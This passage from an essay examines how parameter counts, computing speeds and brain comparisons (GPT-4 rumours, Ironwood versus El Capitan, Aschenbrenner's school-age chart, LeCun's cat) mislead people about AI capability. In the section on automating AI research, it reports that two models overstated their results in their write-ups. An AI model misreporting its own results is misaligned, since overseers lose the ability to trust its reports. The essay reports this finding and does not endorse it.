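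Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, describes what happened next in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, an essay in which he accepts part of the blame. On 11 September 2021 he published an article, writing in the headline that GPT-4 "will have" 100 trillion parameters, 500 times as many as GPT-3. He left both Feldman and the word "about" out of the headline. He quoted Feldman accurately in the article but then wrote that GPT-4 would come out in "a few years", which is sooner than "several". He had no way to check the claim and accepted it as true. About 100,000 people viewed the article, and most of them found it through Google.

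Some readers took the number as a sign that human-level AI was near. In *Rumor*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user called daveshapautomator wrote that if the report was true, people could expect AGI or superhuman intelligence "within a few years", with cost as the only remaining barrier. In the same post, he wrote that his own calculations kept giving 2040 as the year when computers would match human brains. The rumour seems to have persuaded him, at least briefly, to expect superhuman AI more than ten years before his own estimate of when the hardware would be ready.

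Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the rumour in September 2021, when somebody asked him about Feldman's statement at an online meeting of about 250 people, most of them from the LessWrong forum. According to notes summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI*, he said that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. He said GPT-4 would probably be little larger than GPT-3 but would use much more computation.

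The denial was unlikely to spread as widely as the original claim. Altman had wanted an informal conversation, so he asked the person who wrote the notes to take them down, and another participant complained that they left out much of Altman's hedging. The notes also contained at least one error, since they described GPT-4 as text-only and the finished model could also take in images. Still, members of OpenAI's forum cited the denial in replies to the post about superhuman AI, and the person who wrote that post agreed that Feldman might have misunderstood or speculated.

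Romero waited until April 2022 to publish a correction, which eventually got about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original article. He also put a warning at the top of the original. The claim kept circulating anyway, and on 1 November 2022 a blogger reposted the old article as *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2022).

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and a chart that had been circulating for some time reached a huge audience. It showed GPT-3 as a small dot and GPT-4 as an enormous circle, labelled with their supposed numbers of parameters. Two versions on Twitter had 5 million views between them. The people who posted the chart usually gave no source, and added comments such as that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy". Juan_Olano, a member of a forum for people learning about AI, shared a copy from LinkedIn, explained that the numbers were "the parameters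 used by each one of these 2 models", and said that GPT-4 was due within months. By this stage, people repeating the claim had dropped Feldman's name, the doubt about what OpenAI had told him, and the expected wait of several years. They also left out Altman's denial, which a short search would have found.

The circle may have come from a direct comparison with the brain. In March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman told Altman that the image was from a talk Fridman gave when GPT-3 came out, in 2020. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he recalls discussing the number of synapses in the human brain and where language models were heading, and using the name GPT-4 when he should have said "GPT-N", meaning some later model. People then took a picture of the slide without the explanation. If he remembers correctly, the 100 trillion on the chart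 was originally a count of synapses, and GPT-4 had been linked to it a year before Feldman spoke to Wired. Romero thought Wired was the first public source, but the picture may have come from Fridman and the apparent confirmation from Feldman.

In January 2023 an interviewer asked Altman about the claim again, this time on the record, and he called it "complete bullshit". Futurism quotes him as saying that people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be", because they expected something close to an AGI. But Romero found that correcting people one by one still had little effect.

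### The size of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 but did not disclose its size, citing competition and safety. The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters* says that the news site Semafor reported 1 trillion parameters, based on eight anonymous sources. The research firm SemiAnalysis later reported about 1.8 trillion. If these figures are right, the rumoured 100 trillion was 55 to 100 times too high. The notes from 2021 were also inaccurate, though by much less, since GPT-4 would be six to ten times as large as GPT-3.

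Hardly anyone minded that GPT-4 had only one or two per cent of the 100 trillion parameters people had been promised. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the first version of ChatGPT had scored in the bottom tenth. Someone who judged GPT-4 by its size alone would have expected a failure.

Altman told Fridman that people were caught up in a race for more parameters, as they had once been in a race for more gigahertz in processors. Buyers eventually stopped asking about gigahertz because they cared about what a device could do. Altman had a reason to play down parameter counts, since his company keeps its own secret, but good evidence supported him. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280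 billion. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text and did better on nearly every test.

### Parameters that do little work

A developer can also increase a model's parameter count with little extra computation. The most common way is a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token (a word or a piece of one). In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Only those experts process the token. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, and the router learns during training which ones to use.

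Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that Cerebras began to run on its machines in 2026, is an example. VentureBeat describes it as a trillion-parameter model, and a Cerebras director offered it as proof that the company could "do the largest models". My AI News reports that it has 384 experts and uses 32 billion parameters for each token, about 3% of the total. By Cerebras's 2021 measure, the model is 1% of a brain if all its parameters are counted, or 0.03% if only those used for each token are counted.

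One argument for using the larger number is that synapse counts include the brain's quiet neurons, even though only a small share of neurons fire at any moment. Idle experts likewise store things that the model has learned and may need later. But extra experts add much less capability than the total suggests. In December 2021 Google described GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model that used 97 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters for each token. GLaM had nearly seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but did only somewhat better on average over 29 language tests, though this was a good result for the computation it used.

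Recommendation systems, which choose the videos and advertisements that people see online, can reach much higher parameter counts. They keep a lookup table with a row of numbers for each user, each video and many other items. The numbers describe things like a user's tastes, and they count as parameters because training adjusts them. A table with a trillion rows of 100 numbers each has 100 trillion parameters. To make one prediction, the system reads the few rows it needs and passes them to an ordinary neural network, which may be small.

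In November 2021, less than three months after Cerebras's announcement, Xiangru Lian and colleagues described Persia, a system for training such recommenders. They had developed it at the Chinese video company Kuaishou with researchers at ETH Zurich, and tested it with up to 100 trillion parameters. They wrote that the lookup table can hold more than 99.99% of the parameters in models of this kind. In the largest model, the network that does most of the computing would then have fewer than 10 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's. They ran the full-size test on rented Google computers with artificial data to measure how fast training ran.

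Persia had as many "synapse equivalents" as the brain in Cerebras's press release, and it had actually run training steps with them. If parameter counts measured capability, it should have been the most capable AI in the world by a wide margin. But even a fully trained version would only have predicted what people were likely to click on or watch.

A second project used mixture of experts to train language models on a new Sunway supercomputer. A Chinese team described the software in a 2022 paper, *BaGuaLu: Targeting Brain Scale Pretrained Models with over 37 Million Cores*. The team trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10^18 operations per second, and reported that the machine could train one with 174 trillion, which they said rivalled the number of synapses in a human brain.

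As with IBM's simulation of 137 trillion synapses ten years earlier, the achievement was to make a program run efficiently on an entire supercomputer. The team mostly reported measurements of speed, and did not report a fully trained model with 174 trillion parameters or test what one could do. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed what most people thought AI could do, although its underlying model was probably hundreds of times smaller.

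### Graphcore's ultra-intelligent computer

Graphcore, a British chip company that competed with Cerebras, made the largest promise of this kind. In March 2022 it said it was developing a computer that would exceed the "parametric capacity" of the human brain. The machine would do more than 10^19 operations per second, have up to four petabytes of memory and support models with up to 500 trillion parameters. Graphcore planned to deliver it in 2024 for about $120 million.

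Graphcore called the machine the Good computer, after the mathematician Jack Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Graphcore also talked of ultra-intelligence, but while Good had defined his machine by its capability, Graphcore's specification covered memory and speed, and did not imply that a model running on the computer would outperform a person at any task.

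The margin over the brain also depended on allowing only eight bytes per parameter (four petabytes for 500 trillion parameters). At the 20 bytes Cerebras allowed in 2021, the same memory would hold 200 trillion parameters. At the 50 bytes the company allowed in 2024, the memory would hold 80 trillion, too few to match a brain even by Cerebras's measure.

Graphcore never delivered the Good computer. It struggled to sell the chips it already had, and in 2022 it lost about $205 million on revenue of $2.7 million. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought the company in July 2024, the year the machine was due, for a reported $600 million, less than investors had put in.

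## Growth in computing power presented as growth from child to expert

Cerebras and Graphcore compared the size of a machine with the size of a brain. Other comparisons track the growth of computing power over the years and label its stages "preschooler" or "high schooler", so that a rising line looks like a child growing up. In the best-known example, the essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. His chart depends on figures for computing power, which companies can make very large even without a comparison to a child or a brain.

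### Google's comparison with El Capitan

In April 2025 Google announced Ironwood, an AI chip that it links together in "pods" of up to 9,216. The announcement, *Ironwood* (2025), put the speed of a full pod at 42.5 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s) and that of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, at 1.7 exaflops. Google concluded that the pod had more than 24 times El Capitan's computing power, and called the chip's peak speed "a monumental leap in AI capability".

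The two figures measure different kinds of arithmetic. Google counted operations on 8-bit numbers, whereas El Capitan's 1.7 exaflops came from a test that uses 64-bit numbers. Google mentioned the 8-bit format only in its chart captions, but four months later its engineers Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) put the precision right beside the 42.5 exaflops in *Ironwood*, their slides for a chip conference.

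El Capitan can work with 8-bit numbers too. AMD, which makes its chips, rates each one at 1.96 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, sixteen times its best speed at 64. The laboratory's own description, LLNL's *Reference Systems*, lists 44,544 of these chips, so:

44,544 × 1.96 × 10^15 = about 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 87 exaflops

At equal precision, El Capitan is about twice as fast as the pod. Timothy Prickett Morgan of the website The Next Platform made this calculation soon after the announcement and called Google's comparison "perfectly silly", according to TechRadar's *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster* (2025). He found the same twofold difference at 16 bits.

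Google had also compared a peak speed with a sustained one. A chip's maker calculates its peak speed by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per second, which assumes that no unit ever waits for data. Sustained speed is measured while the machine does a job. The pod's 42.5 exaflops was a peak speed, while El Capitan's 1.7 exaflops was its sustained speed on Linpack, a test in which the computer solves an enormous set of simultaneous equations.

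A company can quote a peak performance figure for a machine it hasn't finished building. In TechRadar's *How do these snort your coffee numbers arise?*, the supercomputing expert Douglas Eadline calls one such figure silly because "no AI was run on this unfinished machine".

El Capitan's speed depends on how it is measured, as the table shows. The Linpack, HPCG and 64-bit peak figures are from TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, and the mixed-precision figure is from ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*. The last column divides each speed by 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain-compute estimate that Cotra started from.

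| Speed of El Capitan | Exaflops | "Human brains" |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained on the HPCG test, 64-bit | 0.017 | 17 |
| Sustained on Linpack, 64-bit | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| Peak, 64-bit | 2.8 | 2,800 |
| Sustained on a mixed-precision test | 16.7 | 16,700 |
| Peak, 16-bit | 44 | 44,000 |
| Peak, 8-bit | 87 | 87,000 |
| Peak, 8-bit, with structured sparsity | 175 | 175,000 |

Computers run HPCG so slowly because, as in many scientific simulations, the processors spend most of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. In the bottom row, the manufacturer also counts multiplications that the chip can skip if developers set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern.

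The highest speed is 10,000 times the lowest, and Carlsmith's range for the brain is equally wide. By choosing a figure from each range, a speaker could describe this one machine as equivalent to a sixth of a brain or to 17 million brains.

Even the ranking of the machines depends on which test is used. In June 2026 LineShine, a computer in Shenzhen, overtook El Capitan on Linpack with 2.2 exaflops, and it was still first in November, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported. On the mixed-precision test it scored 7.9 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's score, because it has no chips designed for that kind of arithmetic.

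In Google's defense, AI models run well on 8-bit numbers, so its customers have little use for a 64-bit speed. Google could also have made an honest comparison that still flattered Ironwood. At 8 bits, the pod has half of El Capitan's peak speed but uses only about a fifth as many chips and roughly a third of the power. That is a good engineering result, but it is harder to advertise because Ironwood is the slower machine.

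VentureBeat's *Google's new Ironwood chip is 24x more powerful* attributed the combined speed of 9,216 chips to one chip. By Google's own figures, one chip has less than 1/300 of El Capitan's speed, even with the mismatch in precision. A year later, The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* still repeated the ratio of 24.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Shorter number formats also explain part of the growth that chip makers report from one generation to the next. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, showed that the speed of one Nvidia chip at running AI models had risen a thousandfold in about ten years. It went from about 4 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion. Unusually for a company with such a number to advertise, Nvidia then explained where it came from:

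| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 8 | 16 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |

Multiplied together, these make 1,000. Better manufacturing, which most people would probably guess was the main cause, accounts for a factor of only 2.5.

Shorter numbers help because their circuits are smaller and use less energy. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes about a fifteenth of the energy needed for 32-bit ones, on less than a tenth of the chip area. Instructions that do more arithmetic at once save energy by reducing overhead. A chip uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch an instruction and its data, and 1.5 to do a simple 16-bit multiplication and addition, so preparation takes twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. If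 one instruction multiplies whole grids of numbers, the overhead drops to 22%.

Without the factor for number formats, the thousandfold gain shrinks to about 60-fold, or a doubling every 20 months instead of every year. Without the factor for skipping zeros as well, the gain is about 30-fold, or a doubling every two years.

The thousandfold figure is still accurate, since developers can run a model that much faster if it tolerates low precision, as most do. But the largest factor was smaller number formats, and engineers can't keep shrinking those for long. A later version of the slide, which the National Academies put online, shows a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years, partly from 4-bit numbers and partly from using twice as much silicon. Engineers can halve a 4-bit format only twice, which leaves one bit per number.

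Low precision may even be the right choice for a comparison with a brain, since a synapse's strength holds about five bits at most, according to the estimates Carlsmith collected. But a trend that starts with high-precision calculations and ends with low-precision ones overstates how much the chips improved, because part of the increase comes from the change in precision.

### Aschenbrenner's chart

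Aschenbrenner's chart shows effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), on a scale where each step up is a factor of ten. Beside the line, he marked what kind of person each level corresponded to. His figures for training compute and the descriptions in *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, show what lies behind each label:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | What the model could do |
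|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10^21 | Preschooler | Sometimes put together basic sentences |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Elementary schooler | Some simple tasks, with clear instructions |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | Smart high schooler | Complicated code, long essays, fairly hard maths |
| Not yet built | 2027 | – | Automated AI researcher | – |

Aschenbrenner argued that AI jumped from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high schooler in four years, and that another jump of the same size should follow by 2027. He wrote that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

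The line is a reasonable estimate. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so even the third figure is uncertain by a factor of five. The estimate of the gain from better algorithms is rougher still. Aschenbrenner put it between tenfold and a hundredfold over the same period, and his caption calls the estimates rough. He assumed that computing power and algorithms would each contribute half an order of magnitude a year in the future, so effective compute would grow tenfold annually. This projection has held up very well, as the later estimate in Alexander's retrospective is 10.7-fold.

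The 2027 date follows less directly from the trend line than it appears to. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took between four and a half and six orders of magnitude. At one order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a second jump of that size would finish between late 2027 and early 2029. To be confident of 2027, he also needed what he called "unhobbling": changes that let a model make better use of what it has learned, such as reasoning step by step, using tools, and working for a long time as an agent instead of answering one question. He expected a lot from these changes but left them off the chart, and it is hard to see how he could have drawn them, since nobody knows how to convert a gain such as access to a web browser into orders of magnitude.

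The school-age labels are not based on any test. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the description of GPT-4 as a bright high schooler the argument's first "leap of faith" and notes that it is the baseline for the rest. If GPT-4 was more like a ten-year-old, an equal jump would end short of an AI researcher, even though the measured points on the chart would be the same. It is also easy to add grades. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* describes the AI of 2022 as "roughly a dumb high-schooler", and that label fits the line as well as any other would.

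The fourth label names a highly selective job, while the earlier ones name stages of growing up. A preschooler is about four and a smart high schooler about seventeen, so a second jump of thirteen years would produce a thirty-year-old, and most thirty-year-olds cannot do AI research. The chart switches from stages of maturity to a job at the point where its line passes the end of the data and becomes a forecast.

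### A shark, an orca and a whale

Two weeks before the essay came out, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, used sea animals to show an audience of software developers how the company's supercomputers for OpenAI had grown. The machine that trained GPT-3 was a shark, the one that trained GPT-4 was an orca, and the newest was a whale. Scott said that one can build a great deal of AI with a whale-sized supercomputer.

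Scott gave no number of chips or operations, and the audience couldn't work one out from the animals. A blue whale is about four times as long as an orca and more than twenty times as heavy, but their brains weigh about the same, so people could have come away with very different ideas of the increase. His comparison was milder than IBM's use of a cat, because he was comparing the sizes of machines and never suggested that the next model would have the mind of a whale. But he still invited people to expect something enormous from OpenAI's next model, without giving them a figure they could check afterwards.

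In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. Its test results were mixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 correctly answered about 63% of a set of hard factual questions, against 15% for o3-mini, a small and much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. But o3-mini did better on a mathematics competition for high school students, scoring 87% against 37% for GPT-4.5.

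### Whether one line can stand for many abilities

Charts like Aschenbrenner's have real evidence behind them. For years, researchers have found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls along a smooth curve as training compute increases. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers fitted a curve to much smaller models:

Loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is a negative number, and c is the error that remains however large C becomes. Each small model had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The researchers also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve some programming problems. Few technology forecasts are as precise as these, and Aschenbrenner was right that many people who dismissed further progress had ignored them.

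No point on the loss curve corresponds to the abilities of a high schooler, and OpenAI's researchers said that some abilities remained hard to predict. School age is a useful summary for children because their abilities grow roughly together, so a teacher who knows that a girl is ten can guess fairly well how she reads, adds up and handles disappointment. A school age does not predict an AI model's abilities in the same way. GPT-4 did very well on the bar exam, which no high school student would be expected to pass, but djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people were mocking the best models that same year because they could not reliably multiply numbers. o3-mini and GPT-4.5 also cannot both be placed on one scale of maturity, since each was far ahead of the other on something.

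Labels such as "high schooler" convey the size of an improvement well to people who have never heard of loss, and a defender could say that is all they are meant to do. But they also lead people to believe, wrongly, that the model can do the other things a seventeen-year-old can do, such as hold a summer job.

### What AI can do in late 2026

In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond the second jump that Aschenbrenner described. djbinder, writing on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of them, working with the company's internal Claude models.

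The results extend beyond a few celebrated problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses 372 results that OpenAI published on a single day in October. OpenAI's model solved 63% of these problems completely and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 major open problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. The others required a general argument, so the model was doing more than searching quickly through cases.

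But Aschenbrenner's forecast was about AI research, where the evidence is much weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field. The researchers asked two AI models to match a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the technique, and both could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

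The experiment used only one technique. It was a demanding choice, since its inventors had published it because it worked, and most human researchers would also fail to match it on demand. The test is also fair only to models trained before the technique became public, so it will always lag somewhat behind the newest models. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, and even they did not fully match it.

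More recent evidence covers the newest models but addresses a different question. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Such an index is a much better measure than a school age because anyone can look up the tests behind it. But it has a milder form of the same weakness, since the two top-scoring models still fell short at an ordinary research job.

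The direction of change supports Aschenbrenner. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report tests of public models by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The tests showed that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are improving rapidly, and that this improvement is getting harder to measure. Such tests are difficult partly because finding out whether a model can do work that takes an expert a month usually requires paying experts to spend a month doing it.

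A likely reason for the gap between mathematics and AI research is that proofs are easy to check. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete, computer-verified proof. A model can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and learn from every failure, whereas testing an idea for training AI may take days of expensive experiments. Owen and Bye's list of what AI can already do in AI research includes software engineering and improving a clearly defined score, which are also fairly easy to check. Choosing what to try next and admitting that it failed are harder to score.

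Aschenbrenner may still be right about 2027, and he estimated the growth of effective compute much better than Cotra did. But the labels were a poor guide to what AI could do. Someone who took them literally in 2024 would have expected AI at the end of 2026 to be something like a good university student on the way to a first research job. They would have been far too pessimistic about mathematics, where AI has settled questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer for over a century, and too optimistic about the tasks that a new employee at Epoch has to get right.

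## Yann LeCun's cat: the same comparison used to say AI is far behind

People who think human-level AI is a long way off also compare machines with brains. In February 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the World Government Summit in Dubai that the largest language models were about the size of a cat's brain and less intelligent than a cat. Journalists took the comparison seriously because LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks.

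### The cat in Dubai

Cao (2024), in *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*, reports his arithmetic:

800 million neurons × 2,000 synapses each = 1.6 trillion synapses

Like Cerebras, LeCun treated a synapse as equivalent to a parameter. According to a widespread report, GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, 1.76 trillion in total, so the model and the cat were almost equal by this measure. But a cat can remember, plan complicated actions and understand the physical world, and he thought it even reasons better than the biggest models. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his conclusion that "we are missing something conceptually big".

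LeCun's argument is better than most capacity comparisons because it offers a counterexample to the inference Cerebras invited, that similar size means similar ability. If a model is as large as a cat's brain and still can't do what a cat does, size alone does not produce a cat's abilities.

LeCun also told the audience that human-level AI is far away, but that doesn't follow. Somebody might find the missing idea in a year or in fifty, and we can't tell which from the size of a cat's brain. He still used the cat to argue that people had little to fear from AI. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes his reply on X to people who wanted urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than humans. He said researchers first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something that could outsmart a house cat.

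The linguist Mark Liberman objected on Language Log that a synapse and the cells it joins are much more complicated than a parameter. If so, GPT-4 is effectively smaller than a cat's brain, and its size might explain its shortcomings. But a reader commented that much of a cat's brain controls balance, muscles and heartbeat, so a language model of equal size has more capacity left for reasoning. Liberman also pointed out that "smart" can refer to many different abilities, and that cats can't summarise the news.

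### Why IBM's cat was bigger

IBM's 2009 cat-scale simulation had more than five times as many synapses as LeCun estimates for a cat's whole brain. The simulation was larger than a real cat's cortex, but IBM's figure for the real cortex, just over six trillion synapses, is still nearly four times LeCun's figure for the whole brain.

Part of the difference comes from the number of synapses per neuron. LeCun assumed 2,000, while Modha reports that IBM's models had between 5,485 and 10,000, depending on which biological measurements the team used. The neuron counts also differ. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, dissolved half of one cat's brain in detergent, counted cell nuclei in samples of the liquid, and doubled the result. They found 1.2 billion neurons in the whole brain, 50% more than LeCun's figure. Only 250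 million were in the cortex, about a quarter of the number IBM used.

Nearly four-fifths of the cat's neurons were in the cerebellum. Most neurons there are tiny and receive only a handful of connections, so an average from the cortex doesn't apply to the whole brain. Even for the cortex alone, the choice of figures changes how large GPT-4 appears:

| Cat | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Synapses | GPT-4's size in cats |
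|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures, whole brain | 800 million | 2,000 | 1.6 trillion | 1.1 |
| IBM's figures for a real cat, cortex | Almost 1 billion | Over 6,000 | Over 6 trillion | 0.3 |
| 2017 count, cortex, with LeCun's synapses | 250 million | 2,000 | 0.5 trillion | 3.5 |
| 2017 count, cortex, with IBM's highest figure | 250 million | 10,000 | 2.5 trillion | 0.7 |

LeCun's argument is stronger if GPT-4 is 3.5 times the size of a cat's brain. If it is less than a third of the size, someone could reply that the model just needs to be larger, which is the conclusion he wanted to rule out.

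LeCun could also have picked a brown bear. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found almost exactly as many neurons in a brown bear's cortex as in a cat's, though the bear had eight times as many in its whole brain. Saying that the model was as big as a bear and still not as smart would have been just as defensible by the cortical count, but it would have made the model sound much more formidable.

### Bees and single neurons

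In *Have we crossed the AI event horizon?*, Lewis Liu, co-founder of the AI company Eigen Technologies, disputed on mathematical grounds Sam Altman's claim that AI was past the "event horizon". He put the human brain at 100 to 500 trillion synapses and GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, or roughly 1% as many. He added that a honeybee has about as many synapses as GPT-4 has parameters.

The honeybee comparison is a mistake, because a bee has too few neurons for 1.8 trillion synapses. Stone puts a bee's neurons at about 100,000, and other counts go up to about a million. Even with a million neurons, each would need nearly two million synapses, hundreds of times as many as a human neuron has. Liu's readers would have pictured GPT-4 as an insect, while people who heard LeCun describe the same model would have pictured a cat.

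Liu also mentioned that Broca's area, a region that helps produce language, takes up less than 1% of the brain. This weakens his case, because a language model 1% the size of a brain might be large enough to handle language. He conceded that models might grow to human scale within a few years, but thought this wouldn't help much, because their performance was already levelling off as they grew.

An essay in *The Algorithmic Bridge* makes the gap between AI and the brain look wider by measuring the brain in artificial neurons. It takes the networks that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron, multiplies the number of layers by the units in each, and gets 640 to 2,048 artificial neurons for every biological one. By that measure, a brain is about a thousand times larger than its neuron count suggests. The essay includes the caveat that this doesn't prove a biological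 neuron has a thousand times the computing power of an artificial one.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's other comparison concerns experience. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, set the text used to train a language model beside everything a child sees by the age of four:

Model: 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second = about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes

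By this count, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model, and overtakes it after about 300 hours awake. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text. On the Lex Fridman Podcast the same month, LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world rather than from language.

The figure for the child depends on how much data the optic nerves carry. LeCun's assumption works out to 160 megabits per second for both eyes, but other estimates run from about 1 to 10. At 10 megabits per second, the child has received three to four times as much data as the model was trained on, but at 1 megabit per second the child has received less.

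LeCun has since changed his numbers, though he draws the same conclusion from them. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that a four-year-old's visual input and all the text on the internet each come to about 10^14 bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. A little over two years earlier, he had put the child's total at 50 times the text total. Part of the change comes from his now counting the whole internet, but his figure for the child also fell about tenfold.

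Even an exact count of bytes would not measure what a child learns from them. At LeCun's original rate, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns next to nothing. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data. LeCun grants that video is highly repetitive, but argues that it contains a lot of information about how the world works, such as how things fall and move.

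Counting words reverses the comparison. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a four-year-old has heard at most 105 million words, and calls even that a ludicrously high estimate. The model on LeCun's slide had read 7.5 trillion, more than 70,000 times as many. The paper also argues that language models don't learn the way a general intelligence would, but it objects that they need too much data, while LeCun argues that they have had too little compared with a child.

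LeCun's own research casts doubt on the idea that the amount of video matters most. While he was at Meta, the company trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, a version of the model could plan the movements of a robot arm, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. This is a good result, but the model still can't do most of what a four-year-old does. By LeCun's reasoning about the cat, the model must lack something other than hours of video.

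### Hinton's opposite conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, started from almost the same ratio as Liu and took it as a sign that AI might already be ahead. He had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, reports that Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at 500 billion to a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain, but said GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he said this suggests that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

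Liu concluded that a model with 1% of a brain's connections was far behind, while Hinton concluded that it probably had the better learning method. The ratio alone can't show whether AI is far behind, because each man's conclusion also depended on his own judgement of what the model could do. Liu stressed that it couldn't keep learning from experience, and Hinton was impressed by how much knowledge it held.

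Hinton's inference also has a gap, because a language model may hold more facts per connection than a brain even if its learning method is no better. The model has to store knowledge compactly, since it has far fewer connections and far more text to fit into them. A person has about 100 trillion synapses and perhaps two billion seconds in which to fill them, so a brain has little need to do this. Most of the brain's connections also support abilities that a test of general knowledge wouldn't measure, such as catching a ball.

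On a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, Hinton made a stronger argument. He said that people who used to claim brains learn more from less data were comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network. The difference is much smaller, he said, when the student and a trained language model both face a new task. This comparison is fairer because the student has had about twenty years of preparation.

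### The cat in 2026

LeCun's Harvard slides make it possible to check what he expected of language models. He listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines among the things they were not good for. He called models that produce one token after another "doomed", and gave a formula to explain why:

Probability that an answer is correct = (1 − e)^n

Here e is the chance that any one token takes the answer off course, and n is the number of tokens. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Developers have since trained models to detect errors, go back and try again, so longer answers are often better.

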